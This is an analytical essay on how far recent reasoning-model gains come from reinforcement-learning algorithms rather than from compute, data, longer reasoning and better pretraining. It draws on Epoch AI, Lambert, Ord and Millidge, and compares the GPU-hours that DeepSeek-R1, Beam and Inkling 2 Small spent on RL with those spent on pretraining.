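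Epoch AI finds it plausible that the gain is larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison is shaky because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale and may have been far more than tenfold, as described earlier.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking" using the same weights, so Epoch AI could split its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet into two parts. The gain without extended thinking is the contribution of training, and the further gain from switching it on is the contribution of longer reasoning. The two were roughly equal. If they multiply, a tenfold total gain would be about 3.2-fold from each.

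Part of the benefit assigned to training probably came from longer answers rather than better-trained weights, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied the length by a further 10 to 20. The split also assumes that 3.7 is 3.5 with only reasoning training added, but Anthropic calls the version without extended thinking an upgrade of 3.5, which could include many other changes.

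Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in its method. Most model families had too few data points to fit a curve, and some scores may reflect contamination. The pairing of models is partly guesswork, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Pretraining methods also improved over the period the curve covers. If those improvements raised newer models' scores, the curve overstates the effect of compute and is too steep, which makes the gain from reasoning look too small.

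The gain varies by task as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, gained four times as much on a mock AIME as on GPQA diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no benefit, including one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken. Most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points, but benchmarks tend to use closed questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best.

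Epoch AI describes the arrival of reasoning models as a major algorithmic innovation, but very little of the tenfold gain might be algorithmic in the narrow sense. Besides RL, reasoning training introduced new problems to train on, automatic checking, and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and *Tülu 3* did this kind of RL with PPO. OpenAI has not published o1's update rule or a comparison run with an older one. The narrow algorithmic share of this gain is close to zero if PPO would have done nearly as well, but it could be large if o1 needed an update rule that nobody outside OpenAI knew about.

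### RL compute since DeepSeek-R1

The compute going into RL has grown a great deal since then. Lambert compares three models whose developers published enough to allow an estimate:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
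| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimated) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimated) |

Multiplying the chips by the weeks that Marshall reports for Beam's RL run gives the same 7.1 million GPU-hours. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, is much less certain. Lambert notes that the company gave the length of pretraining, under three days, but not the number of chips, which he estimates at about 1,500. With 3,000 chips, the ratio would be 2. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits improvements at every stage, including "more efficient pre-training and a large, unified RL run".

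More efficient pretraining raises the ratio even when RL does not grow. Inkling 2 Small has the highest ratio in the table, yet its RL used only a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's. The number of rollouts is a steadier measure of growth. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about 5.3 million, the first Inkling more than 30 million according to Raschka, and Beam more than 100 million.

GPU-hours also overstate RL's share of the arithmetic. In pretraining, a chip processes all the tokens of a text at once and spends most of its time calculating. When it generates a rollout, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each one, so it often waits for data. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 84% of the chips only generated rollouts. Suppose Beam's run had the same split, and the generating chips did a fifth as much arithmetic per hour as in pretraining (an invented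 figure) while the rest worked at full speed. RL would then account for about 0.55 times the arithmetic of pretraining, instead of 1.7 times.

Neither measure includes the computers that run the isolated environments, or sandboxes, in which the model practises. Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments, on a fleet that peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs. A count of GPU-hours omits a lot of the money spent on agent training.

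Estimates from outside a laboratory can be far off. In 2025, before DeepSeek disclosed its GPU-hours, Epoch AI cited an estimate that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or 20% of the pretraining compute, and generated 2 trillion tokens. Lambert's figure of 5% is based on DeepSeek's later disclosure. R1-Zero's published settings also suggest that the earlier estimate was too high. Its rollouts would total only about 0.21 trillion tokens even if all of them had run to the length limit, though R1's own RL stages would add some more.

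The same Epoch AI article allows a second check. It converts the 140,000 H100 hours of RL training for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra into about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek's 140,000 hours on similar chips would come to roughly the same number, which is a quarter of the outside estimate, even though DeepSeek is one of the most open developers in the field.

A model's scores also don't show how much RL went into it. Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1, though its RL took less than 1% as much compute as its pretraining. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning also scored well, with RL that took less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining. Both were first trained to imitate reasoning written by other models, R1 for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and o3-mini for Phi-4-reasoning, so they learned skills that those models' RL had produced.

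For the largest closed laboratories, the public figures come from analysts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) still described RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining. A SemiAnalysis chart that Lambert reproduces has post-training and RL rising from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are estimates, and the chart covers all of the two companies' compute, not the training of any single model.

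Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, go further and attribute major capability gains to the growth in RL compute. Their best example is OpenAI, which they say used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If they are right, better pretraining can't explain the gains between those models. But new tasks, better rewards, longer reasoning and a better algorithm could also have contributed. Epoch AI's doubt about o3's base model applies to this claim as well.

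### How much does more RL compute buy?

Ord (2025) argues in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* that scores respond only weakly to RL compute. If so, laboratories whose models keep improving must be getting their gains from somewhere else. Ord begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot AIME accuracy against the logarithm of compute, one for RL compute and the other for inference compute, which is spent when the finished model answers a question.

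OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each chart appears to span a factor of 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the RL compute. A later OpenAI chart that continues from o1 to o3 is fairly consistent with this, as accuracy rises from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

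By the same rule, using ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as using three times as many reasoning tokens. This fits the comparison between o1 and o3, since o3 used ten times the RL compute and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. On two other tests, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That would also fit the rule if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did, so the second comparison adds little support.

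Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates equate such a step with about 1,000 times more inference, which by Ord's rule equals a million times more RL compute. The early gains from RL took little extra compute only because RL started from almost nothing. If RL grows from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute rises by about 9%. Once RL has caught up with pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten.

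Ord also attributes more of the first reasoning models' gains to longer reasoning than Epoch AI does. In Ord's example, RL gave a notable boost at a fixed length of reasoning, but reasoning about 30 times longer gave a much larger one. Applying Ord's exchange rate between inference and pretraining to the Claude figures provides a rough check. Using two to three times as many tokens would be equivalent to 1.6 to 2.1 times the pretraining compute, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to 2 for training at a fixed answer length. By this estimate, longer reasoning accounts for most of the tenfold gain, although the exchange rate is very approximate.

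Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply published in February 2026, accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. But it objects that the evidence on slopes is thin, because it consists of a few points read off charts with unlabelled axes, from a company that keeps its methods secret. The objection has force because the slope is in the exponent of the compute estimate, so small errors in it have large effects. Ord's own readings of the o1 chart, 33% to 66%, give 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times the compute, rather than 10,000 times. At 30 points per tenfold increase, it would take 100 times, the same as for inference.

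Epoch AI also argues that the slope of the RL scaling curve can change. It cites ScaleRL, whose curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's on comparable benchmarks, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of total costs, so its early curves may have been shallower than they could have been. Epoch AI suggests that considerable algorithmic progress since then has probably made the curve steeper, "in large part through better and more diverse RL tasks and environments".

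That last phrase counts tasks and environments as part of algorithmic progress. Under the narrow definition they belong with the data, so the reply could be entirely right about the slope even if the update rule's share is small. The comparison with ScaleRL is similarly limited because ScaleRL is a whole recipe, and putting the older loss back into it reduced efficiency somewhat but barely changed the ceiling.

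The slope also determines how much capability a more efficient algorithm adds. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, an update rule that merely halves the compute needed adds about 5 points on the AIME. If RL scales as badly as Ord thinks, efficiency gains of that size add little capability, and only a change that made the curve steeper would add much.

Epoch AI also disputes that long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach a similar score. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so the cost fell by less, roughly threefold in eight months. Some such declines come from training models to reason more briefly, and others come from better chips, cheaper generation and smaller models that imitate larger ones.

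Ord expected cheap RL scaling to end at about the point where RL compute matched pretraining compute. Developers have since passed that point, at least in GPU-hours, and spend more on RL than on pretraining. They evidently think the gains are worth the money. Outsiders can't tell whether performance now rises faster with RL compute or developers are just willing to spend more.

### What practitioners credit

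Millidge argues that forecasters should split progress into compute, algorithms and data, because most of what they call algorithmic progress is better data. Millidge's examples include Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes most of the difference to training data that is larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. Spending on data is further evidence. Scale AI and Surge AI, which both supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from labelling for the big laboratories.

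Data also helped with RLVR, Millidge's main exception. RL began to work on language models partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward by chance. The training environments are data too, and some closely copy websites such as Airbnb and Amazon. Millidge saw signs in 2025 that truly algorithmic progress was beginning to contribute more than it had between 2022 and 2024.

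Millidge acknowledges that these are impressions from experience, and that the essay offers no detailed evidence and is "theoretically just vibes". He proposes a test: train old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. The pretraining grid published in September 2026 was very close to this test, and it showed a larger gain from data than from model design. That supports Millidge's view for pretraining, on small models. Nobody has run the equivalent grid for RL at a leading laboratory.

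Lambert's judgment is more recent and concerns RL directly. As quoted earlier, he sees RL at the frontier as mostly engineering, with a learning signal that comes mainly from data. His December 2026 lecture illustrates this. It reviews the policy gradient, then covers asynchronous training, the mismatch between sampler and trainer, and methods for stale rollouts, including score centering. Score centering is a new update rule in the narrow sense, and Lambert lists developers that have already adopted it. So new algorithms still reach production, but he presents this one as a way to keep a fast, untidy training system from going wrong.

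Thinking Machines' account of its coding gains is consistent with this. Inkling 2 Small was trained on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks in several kinds of agent software. The company improved its synthetic coding data and, for many tasks, added a grader that judged how the model approached the problem as well as whether its code passed the tests. These are all changes to tasks and rewards. However, a product announcement is unlikely to describe loss functions, and a company might prefer not to disclose a valuable one.

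Another change in how laboratories train makes the credit harder to assign. Lambert describes a method in which a developer trains several specialist models, each with its own SFT and RL, and then combines them into a single student model. The student generates its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for them. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra both use this method. A better RL algorithm can then improve the released model only by improving the specialists, and outsiders would be unable to tell that improvement from a better way of combining them.

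### What the laboratories keep to themselves

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-5.6's architecture, training data, or training methods, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI said only that RL rewarded reasoning that led to successful output, which would be true of every algorithm from REINFORCE to CISPO. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version with the most reasoning options, can also use extra tokens at a new maximum setting or divide a task among several copies of itself. A score obtained that way combines the effects of training with those of inference compute, and no one can separate them without the token counts.

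Outsiders don't know which algorithm trained a closed model, how many environments it practised in, how often runs collapsed, or how many experiments came before the final run. Epoch AI warns that those experiments may cost far more than the final run itself. This matters for estimating the algorithm's share, because a stable update rule that prevents ten failed runs is worth a lot to a laboratory but doesn't show up in the final training curve.

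Even when a laboratory describes its training in detail, the algorithmic share is hard to determine. Microsoft AI described its training at length, including a mid-training stage that emphasised science, math and code to prepare the model for RL. Some of the improvement during RL therefore depended on choices made before it began, and the company published no run with the original GRPO for comparison.

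A leading laboratory could still have a much better RL algorithm than any in the literature. Ord argues against a large secret advantage because the leading companies' reasoning models are about equally capable, which suggests that none of them gets much more out of RL than the others. But this only limits the differences between companies. If several of them had found the same improvement, or had learned of it from one another's former staff, their models would still be about equal, and outside researchers who compare PPO with GRPO would not know about it.

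Only a laboratory could determine the algorithmic share for one of its own models, by repeating the RL run with an older, properly tuned algorithm. For a model like Beam, that would take another 7.1 million GPU-hours, and a shorter repeat could miss collapses that occur late in training.
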